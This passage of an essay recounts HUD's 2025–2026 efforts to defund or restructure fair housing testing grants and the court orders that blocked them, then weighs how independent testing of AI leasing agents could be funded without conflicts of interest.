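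The money pays for evidence that HUD would otherwise rarely have. A 2011 HUD study found that almost all testing evidence came from cases involving groups in the program, and that these groups saved investigators time by weeding out meritless complaints. Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the study. The two groups filed the complaint to save the program, but HUD had no obvious reason to overstate their value.

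In February 2025 HUD tried to cancel 78 of the grants. In March a judge ordered it to restore them, but that order lasted only until April 14, according to the First Circuit's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. Dep't of Housing and Urban Development* (2025). HUD then stopped awarding new grants, which it admitted was the first such pause in the program's 30 years, according to Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Sooknanan ordered HUD to make the money available, and the *Joint Status Report* by the National Fair Housing Alliance and HUD describes HUD signing grants afterward.

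HUD announced a larger change on July 2, 2026. Congress had provided $56 million for fiscal year 2025. HUD planned to spend $46 million of it on five awards, including $25 million for a law school, and to offer the other $10 million to state or local agencies. It set aside none of that year's money for the Private Enforcement Initiative.

Few existing groups could have competed for the five awards. By law, such an award can't provide more than half of a group's operating budget in any year. The smallest award was more than $5 million over two years, or at least $2.5 million a year, so a group would have needed an annual budget of about $5 million. Most fair housing groups have budgets between $400,000 and $2 million. HUD also wanted the right to approve the recipients' work plans, and it attached conditions about immigration and "gender ideology."

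HUD called this modernization. It argued that the old process had become formulaic and uncompetitive, and that the program needed to adapt to new technology and to discrimination that is harder to detect. It also pointed out that an earlier competition had given extra points for work on climate change and environmental justice. Previous administrations did use the program to promote their priorities, and a program that funds the same groups year after year may well become complacent. But neither point explains why fewer, larger awards would bring in more competitors.

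On August 26, 2026, Myong Joun, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked the plan for the 2025 money. In *Memorandum of Decision*, Joun (2026) found that HUD had probably acted arbitrarily. In its memo announcing the changes, HUD asserted that they would widen participation but didn't explain how five awards would do that. HUD had also ignored how heavily existing groups relied on the grants. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center, which gets roughly half of its budget of about $800,000 from the program, expected to lay off half its staff. Joun concluded that HUD's stated reasons were a pretext and ordered it to distribute the money as it had the year before.

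The ruling was a temporary order and left the fiscal year 2026 notices in place. Under those notices, groups that won private enforcement grants from the 2023 or 2024 money cannot compete for new ones. Applications were due on November 2, and funded work would not begin until July 2027. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the two groups were also asking the court to set those notices aside. It calls the ruling the third time a court had stopped the administration's attacks on the program, but omits that the first of those orders lasted only a few weeks.

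The program's future also depends on Congress. The administration requested no money for it for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, but Congress funded it for 2026. As of late November, lawmakers had until December 11 to extend federal funding and avoid a government shutdown (Johnson, 2026, *Appropriations Chair Collins Releases FY27 HUD Spending Bill Ahead of Thanksgiving Recess*).

The dispute has already affected what the public knows about discrimination. Fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, about 13 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). The alliance warns against reading this as a decline in discrimination, since some groups had closed temporarily and most had cut services. It has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because groups can't take complaints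 while they are closed.

A government can also discourage particular kinds of tests without cutting grants. Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) lists among the withdrawn documents a memo on testing for source-of-income discrimination, the kind Richardson encountered, and guidance on digital housing advertisements. The memo concerned state and local agencies, so private groups can still run source-of-income tests, but they may find it harder to persuade HUD to pay for them.

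### Who could pay for tests of AI agents

Testers who avoid government money need another source of funding. A group funded by settlements has a reason to choose businesses that will pay quickly over those that do the most harm. A tester paid by the industry it tests has a reason to keep its customers happy, which is the problem with Gray Swan's private evaluations. The table compares these sources with two others that AI testers might use.

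| Source of money | Main danger | Partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | New officials change the priorities or stop paying | Grants for several years, awarded by an independent panel |
| Settlements and legal fees | Testers choose targets that pay quickly | No settlement without a repair |
| Fees from the tested company | The company stops hiring critical testers | The tester may publish whatever it finds |
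| A levy on all suppliers | The industry lobbies to weaken whoever distributes the money | The law fixes the levy, and suppliers can't choose their testers |
| Foundations and members | Donors lose interest or own shares in AI companies | The group names its donors and limits how much each gives |

The levy has a precedent in American accounting. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay fees to support a board that inspects their auditors. A company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its fee. But a federal agency appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so a levy replaces some dependence on the industry with dependence on the government.

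A levy on AI leasing agents could be small. EliseAI's assistants served nearly 2.5 million apartments in 2024, and 10 cents a year for each would have raised nearly $250,000, well within the usual range of HUD's grants. Most of the money would go to people who design the tests, read the replies and argue with the company about them.

Lawsuits are much more expensive and less predictable than testing, so it would make sense to fund them separately. One group could use a levy or foundation money to test many leasing agents and publish the results. A legal organization could then decide which cases to bring and recover its costs from the companies that lost. The testers would have no financial reason to find a violation, as long as the two groups didn't share income.

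A group should limit its dependence on any one funder. If the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center had received no more than a quarter of its $800,000 budget from HUD, losing the grant would have cost it at most $200,000 instead of about $400,000. But small groups can't always find four funders, so a strict cap could exclude them, as HUD's large awards would have.

A group can protect its choice of targets more easily. It could publish a list of the largest suppliers of AI leasing agents and draw the order of testing at random, with a few places reserved for suppliers that renters have complained about. A funder could still stop paying for the tests, but it couldn't quietly remove its own product from the list.
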